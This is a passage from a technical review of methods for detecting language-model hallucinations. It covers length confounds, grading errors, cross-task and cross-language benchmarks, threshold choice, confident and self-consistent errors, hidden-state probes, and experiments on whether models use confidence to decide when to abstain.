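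Althoubi attributes the disagreement to question format. Length had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. Althoubi describes Devic and colleagues' datasets as tests of knowledge and multiple choice, where length varies little. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because those datasets also include trivia questions with free-form answers, where length reached an AUROC of 0.81 in one reasoning model. A simpler explanation that fits both studies is that length is informative when it varies with difficulty. Maths solutions vary in length whether or not a model has had reasoning training, but answers to trivia questions are all short unless the model writes a reasoning trace first.

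Length is a good signal for someone who only wants a warning, since it needs no extra computation or access to probabilities. It becomes a confound when researchers want to know whether another score measures doubt. For example, Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the traces of Qwen3-8B. The count had an AUROC of 0.807 on the maths problems, but this fell to 0.474 after Althoubi subtracted the part predictable from length. Longer traces contain more hedging words, which was enough to explain the result.

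Devic and colleagues instead argue that trace length partly reflects the model's uncertainty. They found that length closely tracks the number of "forking tokens", typically words such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's token entropy is usually high. In their view, a model that reaches many of these tokens produces a longer trace. Subtracting length can't settle which account is right, because it removes what length and hedging have in common whether doubt caused the length or the length made room for more hedging.

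### Errors in the answer key

Length is a worse problem when it affects grading. Many studies decide whether an answer is correct by how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer, measured with ROUGE. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the usual rule, which marks an answer wrong if it scores below 0.3.

If the reference answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris", only one of the model's nine words matches. The answer scores 0.2, so the rule marks it as a hallucination even though it is correct. But the wrong date "14 March 1897" scores 0.67 against the reference "14 March 1879" and passes. Because the rule tends to fail long answers even when they are right, an uncertainty signal that rises with answer length will appear to detect hallucinations when it is actually predicting the rule's mistakes.

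Three people checked 200 answers for the study. Of the answers that word overlap marked wrong, only about 40% really were wrong, compared with 74% for a language model acting as judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers. The study then tested six detection methods with both graders. These are the average AUROCs over three sets of factual questions:

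| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, overlap | Llama-3.1-8B, judge | Mistral-7B, overlap | Mistral-7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore (consistency of hidden states across samples) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank (dimensions the hidden states occupy) | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
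| LogDet (covariance of hidden states in one answer) | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

On Mistral, every method scored lower under the more accurate grader than under word overlap. On Llama, the three methods based on hidden states scored lower and the others improved slightly. Semantic entropy was the best method on both models under the more accurate grader, although EigenScore and effective rank had beaten it on Llama under word overlap. The largest fall was for perplexity on Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584 on one dataset. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall because it divides by the lower score, but it is 31% of the original score. In the same study, simple measures of answer length did about as well as semantic entropy or better.

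On multiple-choice questions, a perfect answer key still has a weakness, because it counts lucky guesses as correct. Althoubi calculates how much this limits the AUROC. If a model has accuracy $a$ and a random guess is right with probability $c$, and the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly, the share of questions it knows is

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

An ideal signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could only separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones at chance level. On a difficult science test with four options, Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386, so it knew about 18% of the answers if it guessed at random on the rest. About 47% of its correct answers then came from knowledge and 53% from luck, which limits the AUROC to 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.735. The agreement between its sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.605, which looks much better compared with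 0.735 than with 1.

### Different tasks and languages

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets using the same answers and the same grader, GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.54–0.61 |
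| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.54–0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Trained hidden-state classifier (SAPLMA) | 0.74–0.81 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.60–0.73 |

The hidden-state classifier did best here, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 on tasks that require a model to call software tools. But it was trained on labelled answers from the same datasets, so these scores don't show how well it would do on a new task. Access to a model's internals also didn't guarantee good results. On Llama-3.2-3B, one internal method averaged 0.75 and another 0.57, while methods based on text, probabilities and internal states each averaged about 0.66 as a group. Every method in the table performed poorly on summaries.

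All of the more than 500 scores in the study's main results are 0.50 or higher, which is odd because weak signals should sometimes score lower by chance. This could be because the researchers chose the direction of each signal after seeing the labels, which would inflate the scores of the weakest methods.

Semantic entropy was close to guessing on maths in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but Althoubi found that the entropy of eight sampled answers had average AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.88 across maths and multiple-choice questions. A likely reason is that Althoubi compared only the final number or option letter from each response, whereas semantic entropy compares the meaning of worked solutions, which differ in wording and method. Li and colleagues also used only five samples for semantic entropy.

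The link between a signal and correctness can reverse. Althoubi trained a classifier on six signals, including the probability of the final answer's tokens. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability counted towards a correct answer when reasoning was off and towards a wrong answer when it was on. A model has usually committed to an answer by the time it has written a long trace, so the probability of the final tokens may reflect that commitment more than whether the answer is correct. But the reversal is in the weight this signal gets when combined with the other five, so it doesn't prove that a high probability would predict a wrong answer on its own.

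Detectors can also perform worse in a language they weren't trained on. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on hidden states, attention and token probabilities from six models, using English and Arabic versions of the same questions. When tested on Arabic, detectors trained on Arabic had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for those trained on English. When tested on English, the average was 0.72 after English training and 0.58 after Arabic training. The effect varied widely between models. On Arabic, Phi-4-mini's detector scored 0.78 whichever language it was trained on, while the detector for Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, scored 0.79 after Arabic training and 0.43 after English training.

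Token probabilities were consistently lower and more spread out in Arabic, which Alansari and colleagues attribute to its complex word forms. High token entropy in Arabic is therefore partly due to the language rather than to errors. The researchers had to rescale the measurements separately for each language before testing. Otherwise, a threshold chosen on English text would probably flag many correct Arabic answers.

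Their results also show that F1, a popular measure, can make a poor detector look good. F1 combines the share of errors that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right. On an Arabic dataset, the detector had an F1 of 0.98 but an AUROC of only 0.57. Nearly all of Phi-4-mini's answers on that dataset were wrong, so calling every answer wrong would have given about the same F1.

Studies are even harder to compare because researchers treat refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, Li and colleagues exclude refusals, and Alansari and colleagues count "I don't know" as correct. A signal that is high whenever a model declines to answer would score better under the first rule and worse under the third, even if it detected false statements equally well in both cases.

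### Finding the false parts of a long answer

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a reader needs to know which parts to check. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (*HalluEntity*, 2025) labelled 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place name, and found that 15% were false. They then used 17 open models to compute the probability of each token, and tested whether the less predictable units were the false ones.

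With Llama3-8B, token probability and token entropy both had an AUROC of 0.57. The best method, Focus, reached 0.78. It concentrates on names and other key words, adjusts for how rare each word is, and uses attention to carry uncertainty from earlier words to later ones. An average biography has 120 units, of which 18 are false. At the threshold with the best F1, Focus would flag about 31 units and catch 12 of the false ones. Token entropy would catch 15 or 16, but would flag about 90 units, or three quarters of the biography.

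Token scores flag so much correct text because many correct continuations are hard to predict. For example, a biography may list an actor's films in any order, so each title has a fairly low probability even if the actor appeared in all of them. Uncertainty is also highest at the start of a sentence, but Yeh and colleagues found that only 9% of the first six words were false, compared with 36% of the last six. All five methods did badly when a biography contained few errors.

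An important limit of these results is that other models computed the probabilities of ChatGPT's words. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have been more useful. Obeso and colleagues' hidden-state probe did better on a similar task, but it was trained on token labels. Methods that compare whole sampled answers can't locate errors unless they first split the text into claims, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

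### Choosing a threshold when the AUROC is 0.70

Someone using a signal with an AUROC of 0.70 has to pick a threshold and flag every answer above it, and the AUROC alone doesn't say how many errors that will catch. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

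where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to $d = 0.74$, so the curves overlap heavily. With 1,000 answers, of which 250 are wrong, three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 74 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 21% |
| Medium | 125 of 250 | 172 of 750 | 18% |
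| Low | 200 of 250 | 405 of 750 | 13% |

With the high threshold, half the flagged answers are wrong, but most errors go unflagged. The low threshold catches four errors in five, but it flags 60% of all answers, and one in eight of the unflagged answers is still wrong. That could be worthwhile if checking takes little effort, such as when a flag triggers an automatic search, but a person checking the flagged answers would find two out of three correct.

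Braun and colleagues' measurements broadly agree with this. Their models got about 25% of the answers wrong. Discarding answers whose uncertainty was above a threshold lowered the error rate among the rest to 16.2% with the U-Space score and 17.2% with semantic entropy, averaged over all possible thresholds.

The share of right answers that must be withheld to reach a given error rate depends on how the scores are distributed as well as on the AUROC. In the bell-curve model, getting the error rate down to 5% would mean withholding about 96% of the right answers. Yona and colleagues' simulated signal had almost the same AUROC but withheld only 52% of them, because it included a large group of answers that were very likely to be right. Users therefore need to test thresholds on labelled answers from their own task.

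Thresholds also transfer badly between models. When Althoubi trained a combination of signals on one model family and applied it to another, the combination usually still ranked answers fairly well. But for one pair of families the calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination trained on the target family, so the same score corresponded to very different chances of being right.

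A signal that ranks answers decently may still not improve decisions. Althoubi used confidence signals to weight sampled answers in a majority vote. None of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model was significantly better than counting every answer equally. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the unweighted vote 98.5% of the time, and when it differed, it was right only 56.3% of the time.

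### The strongest closed models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Li and colleagues ran some tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and Yeh and colleagues included a few larger models, but only to score text written by ChatGPT. The strongest closed models are missing from these comparisons, mainly because outsiders can't see the data most of the methods need. *SELFDOUBT* notes that commercial reasoning services don't reveal raw token scores or the probabilities of the tokens in the reasoning trace. That rules out token entropy, P(True) in its usual form and every method based on hidden states.

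Outsiders can still use stated confidence and agreement between samples. If the service shows the reasoning trace, they can also measure its length or look for expressions of doubt. *SELFDOUBT* proposes comparing how often doubt and self-checking appear in the trace, partly because trace length and stated confidence are inconsistent across models.

Some evidence suggests that agreement between samples can mislead on closed models too. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The figure is approximate because the data came from students' separate runs and the exact model versions weren't recorded.

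Results from smaller models don't show a clear trend that we could extrapolate. Yeh and colleagues found that model size mattered much less than the choice of method, and in Li and colleagues' tests Qwen3-14B had no consistent advantage over Qwen3-8B. Higher accuracy would make warnings less reliable if the AUROC stayed the same. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the medium threshold in the table would still catch half the errors, but nine out of ten warnings would be false alarms.

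## Which hallucinations leave no sign of uncertainty?

Any uncertainty threshold will miss some wrong answers. Many of these have scores only slightly lower than those of the errors it catches. Others look as certain as right answers, so no threshold on the same signal could separate the two. These errors limit how much uncertainty can explain about hallucination.

### Errors that every sample repeats

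Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, which repeated sampling can catch, but they made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

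They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, using equal numbers of both. These are the lowest and highest AUROCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
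| Hidden-state classifier trained on the same kind of error | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's low AUROC scores follow almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer and 90% of right answers have zero entropy, then 90% of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer are tied. In the other 10%, the right answer has the higher entropy. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.45.

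Newer models also make many errors that show no uncertainty across repeated samples. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question. Depending on the dataset, all the samples were grouped as having the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

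The 99% figure is probably too high. It comes from a dataset of financial texts with easily confused names, and the researchers grouped answers by the similarity of their vectors. Hoche and colleagues found that sentence encoders often produce similar vectors for texts that contradict each other on one fact. On GPT-5.4's answers to this dataset, a measure that used the same similarities without grouping the answers had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.49 for semantic entropy. The sampled answers evidently differed in ways related to correctness, and the grouping hid those differences.

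Token probabilities revealed some hallucinations even when all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning. Pawar and colleagues calculated an uncertainty score from token entropy and the variation in confidence across samples. For these questions, the median score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median right answer, compared with about 50% for a useless signal.

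### Confident errors about facts the model knows

A model that learned a falsehood in training has no reason to be uncertain when it repeats it. It is more surprising when a model gives a confident wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separate these cases with a grid:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
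| **The model does not know the answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To test what a model knows, the researchers asked it each question after three worked examples and collected six answers, one by greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference answer and as unknown if none did, and set aside the 3% to 5% of questions that fell in between. For each of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, about two thirds of the answers on TriviaQA counted as known, and about a third on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

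The researchers then asked the known questions again in different prompts. Some prompts gave the model a persona or contained deliberate typing errors, while others simply asked for accurate answers. The models now got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

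Six matching answers are only indirect evidence of knowledge, so Simhi and colleagues used steering to check the split between known and unknown facts. They subtracted the average internal state for wrong answers from the average for right answers, and added a multiple of the difference to the 48 attention heads that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because the same vector is added for every question, it can only help the model use facts it already has, not supply missing ones. Steering corrected up to 22% of the errors on known facts and less than 8% of those on unknown facts.

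This supports the split between the two groups, but it can't be used to classify individual errors, because about four in five errors on known facts remained after steering. The "unknown" group also probably includes facts that the model would have recalled if asked differently. Kim and colleagues found that 18% to 24% of the errors that had seemed impossible to correct could be corrected when they tried more paraphrases.

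Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that minimized the total number of certain wrong answers and uncertain right answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. This range covers the three models and their instruction-tuned versions, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also checked Gemma-2-27B, whose errors were about as confident as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

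Any imperfect signal leaves some wrong answers on the confident side of the threshold, so these percentages don't by themselves show that confident errors are a special kind of error. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a signal with an AUROC of 0.79 would leave about 28% of the wrong answers on that side. Shares of 9% and 43% would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.97 and 0.60, both within the range of ordinary signals.

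Better evidence is that some questions tend to produce confident errors in a given model even when the wording around them changes. On Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that a model made under different prompts. The average overlap, meaning errors in both sets as a share of errors in either, was between 13% and 41%, compared with 4% to 14% for randomly chosen errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found the same pattern with two other prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27% for errors with a high token probability and under 4% for random ones.

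### False answers based on real associations

A model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may write "Chicago". Training text closely links Obama to Chicago, so the model has a strong association to draw on, but it is the wrong one for this question. If the prompt names someone obscure, the model may have no useful association and just write a plausible city. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated one.

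They tell the two apart by running each prompt twice. On the second run, they block attention from the last token, where the model predicts the answer, to the tokens of the person's name. If the answer depended on the name, the predictions should change a lot. They measure the change between the two distributions, $p$ and $q$, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

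The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap. Suppose there are only two candidate names. If blocking attention changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If it changes them from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is about 0.002 bits. Cheang and colleagues call a wrong answer associated if its divergence is higher than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise.

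Their dataset has 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, so the Chicago error is an illustration and not one of the test cases. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. These are the AUROCs for separating each kind of error from right answers:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
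| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views don't measure anything the model computed, but they predicted errors about as well as the model's own probabilities did. This fits Cheang and colleagues' view that the signals mostly show whether the model is recalling something about the person, not whether the answer is true. A lot of information flows from a familiar name to the last token, and this concentrates the predictions on a few answers whether the resulting answer is right or wrong.

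The masking test exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Blocking attention can change a concentrated prediction a great deal, but it has less room to change one already spread over many names. The test therefore tends to put confident errors in the associated group, which partly explains why token probability fails to flag them. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels make strong attention effects likely, so they also corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token. This affected associated errors much as it affected right answers, and affected unassociated errors less. The similarity between associated errors and right answers is therefore less likely to be just a product of the labels.

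Only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated, so a method can fail on them and still score well overall. Token probability, for example, is useless on associated errors, but with that share it would have an AUROC of about 0.80 across all errors. The share was higher for more famous people. Among the people with the fewest page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among those with the most, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were correct. Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of all errors for obscure people and 29% for well-known ones. Users probably ask about well-known people more often, so associated errors could be more common in practice than in this dataset. Even for well-known people, though, most errors were unassociated.

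Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the model to decline these questions. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 unassociated errors, with the false answers replaced by refusals, and 1,000 right answers left unchanged. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for associated errors only to 33%.

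### When "I don't know" is an option

Some errors may show no doubt because the prompt leaves no room for it. To measure this, Kim and colleagues added a third category, expressed uncertainty, to their semantic illusions and "confabulations". Semantic illusions are errors that some rewording of the question corrects, while "confabulations" here are persistent errors, not arbitrary ones. A wrong answer counts as expressed uncertainty if no version of the question produces the right answer but at least one makes the model decline or hedge.

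They sorted the wrong answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B to factual questions, first with instructions that asked only for an answer, and then with one more instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know":

| | Semantic illusions | Persistent errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With "I don't know" invited | 64% | 4% | 32% |

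Most of the persistent errors therefore came from models that could express doubt when given the chance. However, the rule is lenient, because a single hedge in any version removes an error from the persistent group. The table doesn't show how often a model would hedge in ordinary use.

The definition of a semantic illusion is lenient too. For half of these questions, Gemma answered no more than about 17% of paraphrases correctly, and Llama no more than about 13%. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, a model would fail all six attempts in Simhi and colleagues' test 38% of the time and would almost never pass all six. Simhi and colleagues could therefore attribute an error to missing knowledge when Kim and colleagues attribute it to knowledge the model didn't use.

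Uncertainty-based detectors did worst on the few errors that persisted after the models had permission to express doubt. Seven such detectors missed 50% of these errors on average, compared with 36% of semantic illusions and 31% of cases of expressed uncertainty. Performance varied widely between detectors. Those that read internal states did best on the persistent errors, and those that relied on the model's stated confidence did worst.

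### Can probes catch confident errors?

Errors that look certain in the output may still be detectable inside the model. In Tan and colleagues' tests, classifiers trained specifically on self-consistent errors had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, far above those of semantic entropy. They still reached 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on data in which confident errors on known facts made up 65% of the examples, well above their natural share. The probe did only 1% to 5% better on such errors than existing methods, which included an ordinary probe.

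Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran a stricter comparison of right and wrong answers, using only those that a model repeated in all eight extra samples, so agreement could not distinguish them. The questions came from FinQA, which requires calculations based on company filings. Between 5% and 19% of all answers from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were wrong and repeated in all eight samples.

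Among unanimous answers, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77, which was 0.13 to 0.15 higher than the best signal from each model's output. If reviewers checked 20% of all Qwen's answers, choosing them with the probe would catch 40% of Qwen's unanimous errors, compared with 23% for P(True). The probes' advantage was largest when the model had found the right numbers but calculated wrongly, or had given the answer the wrong sign. It may therefore be smaller for false claims that involve no calculation, such as a wrong birthplace for Obama.

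Two of Wang's controls suggest a more modest reading. A probe trained on a copy of Qwen with random parameters had an AUROC of 0.625 across all answers, just by using surface features of the text. A trained model's probe should therefore be compared with about 0.63, not 0.5. In the other control, a probe that read the hidden state before the model had written anything reached 0.70 to 0.73 among unanimous answers, so most of the signal was about which questions the model tends to get wrong. Reading the answer added about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and almost nothing for Llama.

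Hidden states usually add little to error detection when researchers average over all errors. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) added them to a detector that already used the text of the prompt and answer, token scores and repeated samples. This improved the AUROC by about 0.004 on a task of recalling cybersecurity identifiers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The recall task left little room for improvement because knowing which identifier the model had written was almost enough to tell whether it was real. These averages are compatible with Wang's larger gain because they include many errors that the output already reveals.

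Wang's probes also transferred badly. Training on FinQA and testing on another set of financial questions, or the reverse, lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output signals. One would expect this if a probe learns which types of question a model gets wrong instead of a general sign of error.

### What confidence training teaches

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this idea more directly. They fine-tuned ten open models, each with a linear probe, to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The test questions came from different categories than the training questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 when the models stated their confidence in words without fine-tuning, and 0.73 when the researchers read it from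 the trained probes.

The researchers then examined what the trained confidence was following. For each question, they took the model's accuracy to be the probability it gave the right option, and its consistency to be

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of three others 0.01 has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88. These are the cases that show whether a model has learned to recognise its confident errors.

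On medical questions, the confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. On arithmetic, accuracy had the stronger correlation with confidence, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for consistency.

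Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic categories were all similar, while the medical ones covered separate specialties. When models trained on arithmetic had to judge science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency instead. For individual questions, too, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency.

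The researchers' explanation is that training teaches a model two things. It quickly learns to estimate how concentrated its answers are, which it can do for any question. More slowly, it learns how well it does on particular topics, much as an outside observer could by watching it answer. Only the second helps with confident errors, and it works only on questions similar to those used in training. When the researchers placed the probe halfway through the network, confidence still tracked how consistent the answers were, but largely stopped tracking how accurate they were.

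The experiment covers only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, and consistency and accuracy are strongly related whenever a model knows a subject well. The fine-tuned models could also no longer answer questions, so the results show what a model can learn to predict about the original model, not what a working chatbot monitors. But they explain how a detector could catch confident errors in its own test set and miss them elsewhere.

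A second model may help detect errors that can't be detected from the original model alone. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore passed each question and answer through a second model, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined the probe's output with that of the original probe. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by about 0.06 on average, to between 0.81 and 0.93.

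When the second model was strong enough, the original model's hidden states did not help detect errors. In a test where Qwen2.5-72B checked Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, the best combination of the two gave all the weight to the larger model. Its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the smaller model's own probe. The improvement came from the larger model's knowledge of the subject, not from uncertainty hidden in the smaller one.

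## Does a model act on its own uncertainty?

Uncertainty can explain a model's behaviour only if the model's later processing depends on it. Abstention is the simplest behaviour to test, because an unsure model could decline to answer.

The main causal test is a four-phase experiment by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They took 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA and gave each one four answer options. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". The models had to reply with a single digit and no reasoning, and the team used the probability of that digit as the model's confidence.

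### Adding an option to abstain

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The team recorded the models' confidence, after using 1,000 other questions to adjust the temperature so that confidence roughly matched accuracy. The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining. In the prompt, the team told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

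GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. In the second it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% wrongly, so it was right on 69.1% of the questions it answered. The other models also became more accurate when they could abstain:

| Model | Right when forced to answer | Abstained | Right among those answered | Confidence at which it abstains half the time |
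|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |

The accuracies in the fourth column are calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers. The paper's own figures are about 2 points higher for Qwen and about 3 points higher for Gemma.

The last column is what the team calls an implicit threshold, because nobody told the models how confident they had to be. It comes from a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of abstaining from first-phase confidence $C$ and the difficulty of the question $D$:

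$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

The threshold is the value of $C$ at which this probability is 0.5. For GPT-4o, $\beta_C$ is about −4.9, so the transition is very gradual. With a threshold of 77%, the model would still abstain about 27% of the time at 97% confidence and answer about 27% of the time at 57% confidence. The 77% figure is somewhat doubtful, because the coefficients printed for a regression on confidence alone give a threshold of 56%. Adding difficulty to the regression had little effect, so it shouldn't move the threshold by 20 points. One of the printed coefficients is probably wrong.

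Using first-phase confidence is an important control because it is measured without the option to abstain. When a prompt offers that option, the answer probabilities already partly reflect the decision to abstain, so they would predict it almost automatically.

### How much of the decision does confidence predict?

The team compared confidence with three other possible predictors of abstention. The first was difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. The second was how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia, and the third was a set of ten numbers summarising the question's meaning. In a regression that included all the predictors, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other predictor.

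But confidence predicted GPT-4o's decisions only weakly. The regression on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means predicting no better than the overall abstention rate does and 1 means predicting perfectly. Someone who knew only the overall rate would give GPT-4o's actual decision a probability of 0.50 on a typical question (taking the geometric mean), and also knowing its confidence would raise this to 0.54. The full regression reached 0.139, so most of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions remained unexplained.

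The competing predictors were also fairly weak. The Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, and the team scored those as zero. The ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in a small encoder's representation of the questions. The comparison makes it unlikely that GPT-4o abstained mainly because of a question's difficulty or topic, but a better description of the questions might have explained more of the abstentions.

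GPT-4o's accuracy also suggests that its choice of which questions to answer depended only loosely on its confidence. On these questions, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for thresholds, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of roughly 82%. GPT-4o answered the same share of questions and got 69.1% of those right.

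The team also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. That is reasonable, since 40 abstentions are few to analyse, but it means the finding comes only from models that abstain fairly often when a prompt invites them to.

### Steering confidence up and down

The third phase tested causation by steering Gemma 3 27B, the only model in the study whose hidden states the team edited. The steering vector came from second-phase questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each question, the team calculated a margin:

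$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $C_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $C_{\text{abstain}}$ is the probability of the fifth option. They chose 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, balancing the two groups so that neither favoured a particular digit. They subtracted the small-margin group's average hidden state from the large-margin group's to get a vector pointing towards high confidence. They then added or subtracted this vector at the last token of the prompt on 500 other questions, one layer at a time.

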